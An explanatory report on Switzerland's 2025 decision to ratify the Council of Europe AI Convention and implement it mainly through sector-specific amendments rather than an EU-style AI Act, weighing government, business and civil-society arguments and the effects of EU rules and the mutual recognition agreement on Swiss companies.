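# Switzerland's 2025 decision to regulate AI through sector laws instead of an EU-style AI Act

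## What the Federal Council decided on 12 February 2025

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 February 2025 its government, the seven-member Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing Swiss laws where the convention requires it, rather than write a general law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. It would make these changes sector by sector as far as possible, so a rule on AI in vehicles would go into transport law, and only a few rules would apply across all sectors. Work already under way on AI in sectors such as health care and transport would continue, according to the Federal Council's press release of that day, *AI regulation* (2025).

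The two European texts come from different organisations. The Council of Europe, whose 46 member states include Switzerland, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its conventions bind only those that ratify them. The AI Act is a law of the European Union, to which Switzerland does not belong. It applies to Swiss companies only if they operate in the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, described the decision as an apparent attempt to find a balance between the EU and the United States, where a new administration had recently scrapped its predecessor's AI safeguards.

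### How a Swiss law comes about

Most Swiss bills start with the Federal Council. One of its departments (ministries) prepares a draft, and the government opens a consultation (*Vernehmlassung*) in which cantons, parties and associations comment on it. The government then revises the text and sends it to parliament with an explanatory report, called the dispatch. If both chambers pass the bill, voters can still force a popular vote, called an optional referendum, by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Ratification of the convention follows the same process, according to the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025; below, the Overview), the report by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) on which the government based its decision. The decision of February 2025 therefore changed no law, but set out what kind of law the departments should draft.

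Like many treaties, the convention addresses states rather than people, so ratifying it can require new domestic law. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), a note the law firm Bär & Karrer published the day after the decision, describes the convention as not self-executing, meaning that it does not directly bind private parties and nobody can base a private legal claim on it. By ratifying it, Switzerland would promise the other parties to the convention certain results, such as adequate transparency about AI systems. Parliament would have to change Swiss law where it does not yet ensure those results.

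### From the 2019 report to the Overview

A working group of federal departments, set up in 2018, had already studied the question. It reported in 2019 that the existing general legal framework was in principle sufficient for the challenges of AI, although it saw considerable need for clarification and action in certain applications. Much of Swiss law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies whatever tool a person uses, so a special statute did not seem urgent. In 2020 the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines on AI for the federal administration. It left the rest to the offices responsible for each sector.

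By 2023, ChatGPT had brought generative AI to the general public, and both the AI Act and the convention were nearing completion. On 22 November 2023 the government ordered a study of the options, due by the end of 2024. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023), the study was to build on existing Swiss law, identify approaches compatible with both European texts, and look particularly at compliance with fundamental rights. Compatibility did not require adopting either text, and OFCOM described its brief as leaving the outcome open.

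OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe Division led the work in a group of about 25 federal agencies. The work covered only federal law. The cantons would have to implement the convention within their own jurisdiction, and the Overview contains no estimate of what that would take.

For the international comparison, OFCOM examined 20 countries on six continents between spring and autumn 2024 and found no model that clearly prevailed. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred rules by sector, which they considered better suited to a fast-moving technology. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and the EU states were taking a horizontal approach, in which one law sets principles for all sectors. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States limited themselves to voluntary guidelines for private companies. Very few countries outside the EU had binding AI-specific instruments. The Federal Council therefore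 had no international consensus to follow, though all 20 governments recognised a need to act.

In its legal analysis, the Federal Office of Justice compared the convention with existing Swiss law article by article. It judged existing protection sufficient for the integrity of democratic processes and for public consultation about important AI questions. It found that Swiss rules on transparency, legal remedies and procedural safeguards do not go far enough. It found no Swiss standards corresponding to the convention's requirements for a framework to assess the risks and impacts of AI systems and an effective mechanism to oversee compliance. The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment, but only for the processing of personal data.

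The lawyers saw less to do in other areas of law. They thought the broadly worded clauses of Swiss liability law let courts reach fair results in individual cases, and noted that strict liability already covers self-driving cars and drones. They considered criminal law adequate for crimes committed with AI, at least intentional ones, and saw no need to change patent law for now. Copyright was the main exception, because it remains disputed whether training a model on protected works counts as a use under copyright law. They also found specific gaps in employment law, for instance where software evaluates job applicants.

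OFCOM also surveyed 66 federal agencies, the offices that would have to write the sector rules. Of the 41 that replied, a majority said that a purely sectoral approach was not sufficient. Separate sector projects will not all finish in time, they may contradict each other, and each office has to build up its own expertise on problems that come up in every sector, such as the traceability of automated decisions. About 80% thought an overarching approach would not be out of place, but the respondents still expected sector-specific problems to have sector-specific solutions.

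As a result, the official position shifted somewhat from 2019. OFCOM still called existing law a stable foundation for answering most questions, but it concluded that current rules could not satisfactorily meet its aims for AI regulation.

### What the AI Convention requires

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention) in May 2024. Switzerland chaired the negotiations, in which 57 countries took part. OFCOM's Overview lists the convention's seven principles. States must ensure that the use of AI respects people's dignity and autonomy, that it is transparent and supervised, and that someone is accountable for any harm it causes. It must not discriminate, and it must protect privacy and personal data. The last two principles call for reliable systems and safe innovation.

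To these principles the convention adds duties to provide legal remedies and procedural safeguards and to assess the risks of AI systems.

The convention's wording gives states much discretion. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the typical article obliges each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards a goal but lets the party choose the measures. Under the transparency article, for example, states must have adequate requirements tailored to context and risk, including for identifying AI-generated content, but the article does not prescribe a label or a register. States must graduate their measures according to the severity and probability of harm. The convention does not ban any particular use of AI and only requires states to assess whether a ban or moratorium is necessary.

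Article 3 of the convention treats public bodies and private companies differently, and most of the later Swiss argument depends on this difference. A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. According to the European Commission (2025), a state can do this by applying the convention's obligations to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

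Three declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, show how differently parties can treat private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. A country can therefore ratify the convention and still impose rather little on its companies, but OFCOM concluded that industry self-regulation without any government measures would probably not satisfy the convention.

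The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, works differently. It is in large part product law: it sets conditions under which a company may sell or use an AI system in the EU, and it applies to public and private actors alike. It aims at protecting fundamental rights only indirectly, as OFCOM noted, and gives individuals few rights of their own. The duties depend on the risk of the use. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* distinguishes four levels:

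- **Minimal risk**, such as spam filters and video games: no duties.
- **Limited risk**, such as chatbots and systems that generate content: providers must, for example, inform users that AI generated the content.
- **High risk**, such as systems for recruitment, lending or the diagnosis of disease: the system must, among other things, undergo rigorous testing before it reaches the market.
- **Unacceptable risk**, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their social behaviour: a ban.

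Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules range from transparency duties to stricter requirements for models that pose systemic risks.

The EU has amended the AI Act since the Federal Council's decision. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It added new prohibitions and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In the Overview, OFCOM had expected them to start in August 2027 for products.

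### The approaches in the Overview

OFCOM presented three approaches to the Federal Council, dividing the middle one into a minimum and a more extensive version. Each approach includes the one before it, so sector rules continue under all of them. The table is based on OFCOM's account. The office only outlined the approaches and left the details for later work.

| Approach | Who would have duties | How much law would change | Expected cost |
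|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Authorities, companies or both, depending on the sector | Selective amendments by the responsible offices; no ratification | Lowest, since no coordinating tasks are added |
| Ratify, minimum implementation | Mainly public bodies, plus a limited circle of companies | Cross-sector provisions on transparency, risk assessment and oversight | No figure; extra tasks for existing authorities |
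| Ratify, more extensive implementation | Public bodies and companies to a similar extent | The same subjects in more detail, possibly with new protection against discrimination by private actors | No figure; more requirements for business, perhaps a new coordination office |
| Ratify and follow the AI Act | Public and private providers and users of AI systems | All of the above subjects plus a product law with the EU's risk levels, probably as a separate act | EU estimate for high-risk systems: up to 4–5% of investment, plus 2–5% for compliance assessments |

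The cost column is the weakest part of the comparison. OFCOM stated that it could not seriously assess the financial impact of approaches sketched in such general terms, and it had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market. The percentages come from the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which put the total cost of compliance at between 100 and 500 million euros by 2025. They are a poor guide to the extra burden on Switzerland. Companies already subject to the AI Act through their EU business would probably face no additional costs, and companies without high-risk systems would not have these costs. The ranking, with continuation as the cheapest course, is plausible, but the size of the cost differences between the approaches is unknown.

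The minimum and extensive versions of ratification differ on registration, risk and impact assessments, and supervision. Under the minimum version, the state might have to enter the AI systems it uses in a public register; under the extensive version, companies might have to register theirs too. The minimum version could limit risk and impact assessments to public bodies and a few private actors, and make them less detailed. The extensive version would cover more actors and might require an authority to confirm the results. Authorities such as the data protection commissioner or the financial market supervisor could investigate breaches of the new rules under either version, but only under the extensive version could they receive powers such as issuing orders or penalties. The Data Protection Act already requires that people be told when a decision about them is made entirely by a machine,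 and even under the minimum version parliament could extend this to partly automated decisions.

OFCOM measured each approach against three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights, and increasing public trust in AI. Continuing as before would leave businesses plenty of leeway, but OFCOM thought the aims would be difficult to meet because nobody would coordinate responses to shared problems such as transparency. Ratification would bring that coordination, though the minimum version would protect fundamental rights less comprehensively. Following the AI Act would bring a level of regulation close to that of an EU member state, and it might curb economic development and create new barriers to imports from countries outside the EU. It could also ease exports to the EU, but only if Switzerland and the EU extended their agreement on product checks.

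### The text of the decision

The Federal Council took the middle approach. It adopted OFCOM's three aims, with the addition, already present in the Overview, that fundamental rights include economic freedom. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the same date, sets out the decision in three points:

- Switzerland will incorporate the AI Convention into its law.
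- Where this requires amendments, they should be sector-specific as far as possible. General rules for all sectors are limited to "central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection".
- Alongside legislation, the government will develop measures that are not legally binding, such as self-declaration agreements or industry solutions.

The second point is in slight tension with the Overview, in which OFCOM had written that cross-sector measures appear necessary for ratification in either version. The subjects the government assigned to the draft law (transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision) also all cut across sectors. The government therefore does prefer sector rules, but how much that preference shapes the law depends on how many subjects the drafters consider central to fundamental rights.

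The Federal Council set two tasks, both due by the end of 2026. The Federal Department of Justice and Police, working with the departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs, was to prepare a draft law for consultation. The communications department was to draw up a plan for the non-binding measures, paying particular attention to compatibility with the approaches of Switzerland's main trading partners. Within these departments, the Federal Office of Justice writes the bill and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) handles the non-binding part, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the consultation has since moved to spring 2027 and lists risk assessment among the subjects of the draft law. The original list omitted risk assessment, although it was one of the clearest gaps in the legal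 analysis.

### Minimum or extensive

The Federal Council did not specify in its published decision which version of ratification it meant. A member of parliament soon asked, and the Council replied on 14 May 2025 that the rules will primarily affect state actors. Private actors will also be held accountable "where necessary", when fundamental rights are potentially affected. The exchange is published as *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law website.

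This leans towards the minimum version, which OFCOM had described in almost the same terms, as one that would primarily hold the public sector accountable. But the government did not adopt that label, and its wording is open to interpretation. Employers who use software to screen applicants potentially affect people's fundamental rights, as do insurers who use it to price policies. Whether the law covers many companies or few depends on how broadly the drafters read this condition. The draft's inclusion of non-discrimination does not prove that the government intends a broad reading, but it suggests one, because the constitutional ban on discrimination already binds public bodies while the rules for private actors are fragmentary.

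In the same answer, the government said it opposes a horizontal law devoted solely to the product safety of AI systems. It does not rule out technical product rules for particular sectors, or even bans on certain practices, if they prove necessary, but in May 2025 it considered it premature to name any. Copyright in training data falls outside the direct scope of the convention, and the government is examining it separately. The Federal Council said the draft would take until the end of 2026 because of the size of the project and the required assessment of regulatory costs.

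Albert Rösti, the Federal Council member responsible for communications, signed the AI Convention for Switzerland in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 15 (Council of Europe, 2025). The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to a commitment to using AI responsibly and in accordance with fundamental rights. Signing expresses an intention to ratify the convention but does not create any of its duties.

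The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By October 2026 it had one, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Overheid.nl lists no Swiss declaration on private companies, so Switzerland must still submit one when it ratifies.

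## The case for sector rules, made by the government and business

The Federal Council and the main business associations gave similar reasons against a general AI law. In their view, existing Swiss law already applies to AI, and the authorities responsible for each field can close most of the remaining gaps.

### The argument against a general law

The argument starts from the technology-neutral wording of Swiss law. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks the Gender Equality Act, whether a manager or a computer program sorted the applications. The Federal Council wants to keep this approach. In the Overview, OFCOM lists principles that the government had already set out for new technologies such as blockchain. Under these principles, Switzerland should not fundamentally question its proven legal framework, but amend it where gaps appear and intervene in markets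 only if this makes them more efficient.

economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), a position paper by the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, goes through the areas of law one by one. The Data Protection Act covers personal data that people feed into an AI system as well as data that comes out of it. A deepfake that insults someone can violate that person's rights under civil law, and a deepfake made to deceive can be a crime. If a robot mower cuts down a neighbour's flowers, the neighbour can claim against the owner, and the owner against the manufacturer. The paper concludes that existing law almost always offers an adequate answer. It does find open questions in product liability, where it is unclear whether the law covers AI systems, and it urges Swiss lawmakers to consider them seriously.

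The government also argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on context. For example, a wrong diagnosis can kill, while a poor film recommendation does little harm. Specialised authorities know these contexts. The financial market supervisor already examines AI risks at the institutions it oversees, and the energy office was reviewing AI in its sector when OFCOM wrote the Overview. Sector rules can also be more precise. OFCOM's example is the planned ordinance on automated driving, which could specify what care people must take with such systems and so make court decisions easier to predict.

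The argument from context is correct, but it does not by itself count against a general law, since the AI Act also sets duties according to use. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it relies on the expertise of the federal offices, and most of those that answered OFCOM's survey considered a purely sectoral approach insufficient. Their answers support the Federal Council's mixed approach more than they support sector rules alone.

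economiesuisse also expects a general law to age quickly. Its 2023 paper argues that lawmakers cannot define AI precisely, so a law aimed at the technology would either fail or need constant revision. The history of the AI Act partly bears this out. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service. The EU then amended the act two years after publishing it. But one of those amendments bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which shows that legislators can also update a general law fairly quickly, for every sector at once. The difficulty of defining AI is a weaker objection, because the AI Convention, which Switzerland intends to ratify, already contains a definition.

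The last argument is that an EU-style law would burden companies, especially small ones. Ottavia Masserini, spokesperson for digitalswitzerland, which promotes the country's digital economy, praised the decision's "emphasis on self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy" in Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?*. Business representatives had told OFCOM that they feared the bureaucracy of a full Swiss version of the AI Act. The EU has since acknowledged part of the problem. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the AI Act, legislators wrote that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened a duty to train staff, partly because it burdened smaller companies.

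economiesuisse also points to the economic potential of AI, citing a forecast by the Implement consulting group that it will boost the Swiss economy by 11%. The forecast supports using AI widely, but it does not show that sector rules would produce more of this growth than a general law.

### What the business associations want

The main business associations welcomed the decision. *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) ("Good news from the Federal Council"), which the federation economiesuisse published the same day, called many Swiss laws "AI-ready" and praised the plan for industry agreements and self-declarations. AlgorithmWatch CH and parts of the left doubt that such voluntary measures are enough.

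The associations have reservations about what may follow. economiesuisse rejects AI-specific legislation, especially on the EU model, and wants only selective, flexible changes to existing laws. In 2023 it warned that hasty or excessive regulation could stifle the technology's opportunities. These demands fit the minimum version of ratification better than the extensive one, under which companies would have duties similar to the state's.

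The federation still wants a Swiss approach that is "EU-compatible" without copying the AI Act. It says Swiss rules should fit with those of the country's main trading partners, especially the EU, so that no new trade barriers arise. Other business representatives asked OFCOM to avoid a "Swiss finish". Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation*, a law firm's summary of the decision, explains the term as extra burdens on Swiss companies compared with their competitors in the EU.

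Swiss rules can be "compatible" with the AI Act in two senses. In the first, they are light enough that a company that follows the AI Act automatically complies with them too, which Switzerland can achieve on its own. In the second, the EU accepts Swiss checks of AI products as equivalent to its own, which requires equivalent duties in Swiss law and the EU's agreement. economiesuisse can therefore have a lighter Swiss law that is compatible in the first sense, but probably not in the second.

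OFCOM could not identify a common position on AI regulation among businesses. Very few companies answered its questionnaire about the effects of the AI Act, probably because they had no experience of it yet. Some business representatives wanted to wait and see how EU member states implemented the Act. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, told Swissinfo that Switzerland should adopt an overarching framework closely aligned with the AI Act, since Swiss companies active in the EU have to comply with it anyway.

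### When the AI Act applies to a Swiss company

Meier's point is the main difficulty for the government's case, because the EU is the main foreign market for Swiss AI products and services, and the Federal Council cannot exempt Swiss exporters from EU law.

According to OFCOM, the AI Act covers Swiss companies that operate in the EU market, those whose systems produce output used there, and those that a client in the EU commissions to provide a service connected with a high-risk system. The last two rules prevent companies from avoiding the act by moving their computers out of the EU.

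A Zurich company that uses software to rank job applicants falls under the AI Act if it ranks them for an employer in Munich, even if the software runs only in Zurich. The act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company would have to meet its requirements for such systems. The act does not apply if the company works only for Swiss employers filling jobs in Switzerland.

The Swiss decision therefore relieves companies of duties only on their domestic business. The size of this benefit is unknown, because OFCOM could not estimate how many Swiss products with AI components are used only in Switzerland.

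The following timetable, based on the amended act and the briefing by the European Parliament, applies to Swiss exporters as well.

| Rules | Apply from | Date before the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of existing generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
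| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

### What the MRA covers

Manufacturers of many kinds of product must prove that their products meet a country's safety rules before selling them there. For riskier products, an independent testing body must confirm this through a conformity assessment. The mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU spares companies from doing this twice. According to the Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), a product on the Swiss market can be sold in the EU without additional administrative procedures, and vice versa. Swiss manufacturers in the sectors the agreement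 covers also do not need a representative in the EU.

The mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU covers 20 product sectors, which make up about two thirds of their trade in industrial products by value. Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) found that the AI Act affects 12 of these sectors if the products contain AI, including machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices and motor vehicles. The MRA does not cover the AI Act's requirements. OFCOM therefore expected that a Swiss manufacturer of a high-risk product would need a second assessment by a body in the EU, an authorised representative there for the AI aspects, and the importer's address on the packaging.

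The government's best answer to Meier is that a Swiss copy of the AI Act would not have removed these obstacles by itself. The EU recognises Swiss checks only if Swiss law is equivalent and the two sides have updated the MRA. OFCOM considered an update unrealistic until Switzerland and the EU had concluded their wider negotiations, and did not expect one to be possible before 2028. If Switzerland had adopted the AI Act's duties in 2025, its companies would have borne the costs at home for years without easier access to the EU.

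### Example: a press with an AI safety system

A Swiss company might build an industrial press that EU law requires an independent body to check. An AI camera system stops the press when a worker's hand comes too close. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. Software that only made the press run faster would normally not be one under the amended AI Act.

If the company sells only in Switzerland, it has to follow Swiss machinery rules but not the AI Act. Under a Swiss version of the act, it would also have had to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, so the Federal Council's choice clearly reduces its compliance costs.

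Under the original AI Act, a Swiss machinery maker exporting to the EU would have needed two assessments from August 2027, one under machinery law and one for the AI system. The Digital Omnibus removed this duplication by taking machinery out of the full high-risk regime, which its preamble describes as a move "to a sectoral approach". The requirements remain, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains, and the Commission must write them into machinery law by 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is an upper limit, and DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association that campaigned for the change.

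Switzerland can follow this change without an AI act. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Switzerland has to adopt it to avoid trade barriers, according to *Totalrevision der Maschinenverordnung* (2025), a letter from the KMU-Forum, a federal commission that represents small and medium-sized companies. If Switzerland later also adopts the AI requirements that the European Commission adds, the press maker will have the same AI duties at home as in the EU, under an ordinary sector rule. This supports the government's view that sector law can keep pace with the EU, but it also means that the saving on domestic sales may be temporary.

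Whether a Swiss testing body can check the press for the EU market depends on an update to the MRA's chapter on machinery. Without one, the press maker could lose the recognition it has had until now.

The experience of medical device makers strongly supports the government's position that copying EU law does not guarantee access to the EU market. The EU's new rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, and Switzerland adopted corresponding legislation. But the EU refused to update its mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with Switzerland because talks on institutional issues between the two had made no progress. Since then, a Swiss manufacturer of surgical robots has needed an EU testing body and an EU representative to sell there.

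If such a robot contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer will also have to comply with the AI Act from August 2028. The Digital Omnibus did not move medical devices to a sectoral approach, and DIGITALEUROPE complains that their manufacturers still have overlapping duties under two laws. But by August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people equally well, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before the Act's rules apply can also keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

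### Whether the EU's changes help the Swiss case

The EU's postponement strengthens the case for having waited. The European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A Swiss law drafted in 2025 on the EU model would have copied dates and machinery rules that the EU changed a year later.

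The changes are much weaker evidence that the EU now favours the Swiss approach. It moved only one product group, machinery, to sector law, and required that law to protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act. It kept a general law for the rest, including recruitment and lending. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding but argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. If so, Swiss exporters have gained time as well, but most of their duties will still take effect.

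The MRA could change the calculation further. On 2 March 2026, Switzerland and the EU signed a broad package of agreements that includes an update of the MRA for its 20 product sectors. The update takes effect only with the wider package, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). By 1 October the Council of States, the smaller chamber of the Swiss parliament, had approved everything except an electricity agreement that was not yet ready for debate, according to Südostschweiz's *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut* (2026). The package then went to the larger chamber, the National Council, whose lead committee clearly supported taking up the central part of the package, according to Moneycab's *Nationalratskommission sendet erste Signale für Bilaterale III aus* (2026). The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13,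 with 60 abstentions, according to APA-OTS's *Lopatka* (2026), an Austrian People's Party press release.

If the package takes effect, mutual recognition could return for medical devices and continue for machinery. Switzerland could then try to extend the MRA to the AI Act's requirements, an extension OFCOM considered unrealistic in 2025. Swiss law would need duties equivalent to the act's in key respects, though parliament could place them in the laws for each product group. The government's argument that alignment brings no benefit would then no longer apply to manufacturers, but it would still apply to the recruitment company in Zurich because the MRA covers only products.

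## The case for stronger binding rules, made by AlgorithmWatch CH, the left and the Greens

The main criticism from civil society comes from AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich non-profit that studies how algorithms affect people and campaigns for rules on them. In September 2024, five months before the decision, it submitted an appeal to the Federal Council asking that any future AI rules make protection from discrimination a priority. The appeal was backed by 45 organisations, more than 70 people from science and business, and members of both chambers of parliament from six parties. *Welche KI wollen wir* (2024) ("Which AI do we want"), a position paper AlgorithmWatch CH published that November, describes the appeal and sets out the organisation's other demands. The backing from six parties suggests that concern about discrimination extends beyond the left, although signing the appeal did not commit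 anyone to vote for a particular law.

After the decision, AlgorithmWatch told Swissinfo that the strategy was "a step in the right direction" but "timid and not very far-sighted". It wanted the government to act faster on people's rights, sustainability and the dominance of a few large AI companies. In the same article, Erich Herzog, head of competition and regulation at economiesuisse, defended the lighter approach, saying that a framework based on principles provides legal clarity and can attract investors.

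### What AlgorithmWatch CH wants

AlgorithmWatch CH supports ratifying the AI Convention, which it called an important first step, and wants Switzerland to implement it ambitiously. It prefers targeted measures in different sectors and areas of law, supplemented by requirements that apply everywhere, such as data protection. It does not ask for a copy of the AI Act, and wrote that a single "AI law" would hardly be the right way to reach its aims. It wants the rules to depend on a system's effects, not on a technical definition of AI. Product safety and liability are the only areas where it wants the government to examine how Swiss rules can remain compatible with EU law.

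This is close to what the Federal Council decided, so the business argument against a general AI law largely doesn't apply to AlgorithmWatch CH's position. The two sides disagree about how many binding duties companies should have. AlgorithmWatch CH wants parliament to write the important rules into statutes and not leave too much to technical standards, which it considers opaque and dominated by industry. That objection applies to both the AI Act, which relies on such standards, and the industry agreements that the Federal Council plans.

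AlgorithmWatch CH demands impact assessments of all systems that public authorities use to fully or partly automate decisions. A public register would list each system's purpose, its model, the people responsible and the results of the assessment. Authorities would have to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and give them the reasons and the information they need to appeal.

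The government's own lawyers agree with much of this. The Federal Office of Justice's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the legal analysis behind the Overview, suggests a register with compulsory entries, since federal bodies now report their systems only voluntarily. It also notes that trade secrets, other people's data and criminal investigations can justify limits on disclosure.

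AlgorithmWatch CH disagrees with the government most about private companies. It wants to extend legal protection to cover discrimination by private actors, make impact assessments compulsory, lower the burden of proof for people who allege discrimination and let groups of victims go to court together.

It regards bans as a last resort but still wants to ban biometric recognition in public places, most emotion recognition, certain forms of predictive policing, and social scoring by authorities or companies. In May 2025 the Federal Council considered it premature to name any bans. According to the Federal Office of Justice, the constitution already forbids some of these uses by the state, such as permanent surveillance of individuals for social scoring. The office thought a ban or moratorium could make sense for some private uses, possibly including emotion recognition. Existing law therefore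 addresses fears about the state better than fears about companies.

The demands on large technology companies go well beyond the convention. In *Which AI do we want*, the English summary of the position paper, Müller and Pannatier write, "Today, there is no AI without Big Tech". AlgorithmWatch CH wants the government to consider competition rules that stop dominant companies from favouring their own services. Providers of large generative systems would have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, measure and publish their environmental impact, and answer for working conditions in their supply chains.

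As evidence of the danger to democracy, AlgorithmWatch CH cites its own investigation before the 2023 federal elections, in which large language models very often gave false, misleading or outdated answers to important questions. The investigation covered models from 2023, and it does not show that their answers affected how people voted.

The government has met part of these demands with a separate bill on very large communication platforms and search engines, which it opened for consultation on 29 October 2025. The bill's main aim is to strengthen users' rights, for example through more transparency when a platform removes content or blocks an account, according to OFCOM's explanatory report, *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025). Stronger user rights may make platforms more accountable, but they do little to reduce concentration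 in the AI market.

### What left and Green politicians proposed

In May 2025, the Federal Council answered a question from Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council. The wording that private actors will be held accountable "where necessary" left open whether the critics' main demand would be met.

Another Social Democrat, Barbara Gysi, had filed a more specific motion in December 2023. It would strengthen employees' participation rights when their employer uses AI to make recommendations, forecasts or decisions about them. It would also give employees more information and a greater say, create collective rights to sue, and have the government examine possible penalties. The motion draws on a joint position of AlgorithmWatch and the trade union syndicom, which had commissioned a legal study.

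The Federal Office of Justice found some support for Gysi's case. Swiss employees can elect representatives in companies with at least 50 staff, but the law gives these representatives special participation rights in only four areas, of which only health and safety at work is relevant when an employer introduces AI. Data protection law gives rights to individual employees, although a monitoring system affects the whole workforce. The AI Act, by contrast, requires employers to inform employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

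The office concluded that a separate right to information and participation could make sense. However, it saw a need for new employment rules only on selected points, because general transparency rules could solve some of the problems. It also noted that current law already bars employers from using systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour, and requires them to be able to justify an instruction that comes from a machine.

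Raphaël Mahaim of the Greens filed a motion in 2023 to regulate deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, sound or video). The Federal Council's answer that August relied on the technology-neutral wording of criminal law. The Federal Office of Justice agreed that existing offences cover deepfakes made to defame, defraud or impersonate someone. But criminal law does not help viewers recognise a deepfake, and Swiss law contains no general duty to label AI-generated content. The office thought that introducing such a duty might be appropriate.

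Outside the federal parliament, the Alternative Liste Zürich, a left-wing party in the canton of Zurich, called the decision "too hesitant and too short-sighted". In a February 2025 column, AL Zürich welcomed ratification but read the government's emphasis on business potential as an invitation to companies to choose their own rules. That reading goes too far, because protecting fundamental rights is one of the government's three stated aims. The column closely follows AlgorithmWatch CH's position paper, in places almost word for word, so it shows political support for the demands but adds little new evidence.

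The party also expected the rules to arrive only around 2028 and wanted them sooner. The union syndicom likewise expected a draft to take about two years and the changes probably two more to take effect, according to its resolution for its June 2025 congress, *Mitwirkungsrechte der Arbeitnehmenden stärken!* (2025) ("Strengthen employees' participation rights!"). The Federal Council attributed the wait mainly to the size of the project. The consultation has now been postponed, so the critics' estimates look, if anything, too optimistic.

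### Whether existing law protects people from private companies

economiesuisse considers existing law almost always adequate, but AlgorithmWatch CH believes that it leaves people exposed when a company's software treats them unfairly. The findings of the Federal Office of Justice are the best evidence on this point, and they support each side in part.

Except on equal pay for women and men, the constitutional ban on discrimination does not directly bind private parties, who fall under a patchwork of laws instead. The Gender Equality Act protects people at work in both the public and private sectors, and criminal law forbids refusing someone a publicly offered service because of race, ethnicity or religion. The Disability Discrimination Act is aimed mainly at the state. Anyone whose case fits none of these laws must rely on general clauses, such as the Civil Code's protection of personality.

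Legal scholars had criticised these gaps long before the AI debate. In 2015 a government-commissioned study by the Swiss Centre of Expertise in Human Rights recommended stronger legislation. A year later the Federal Council declined to add a general ban on discrimination to private law or to ease the burden of proof, and said it preferred to act field by field.

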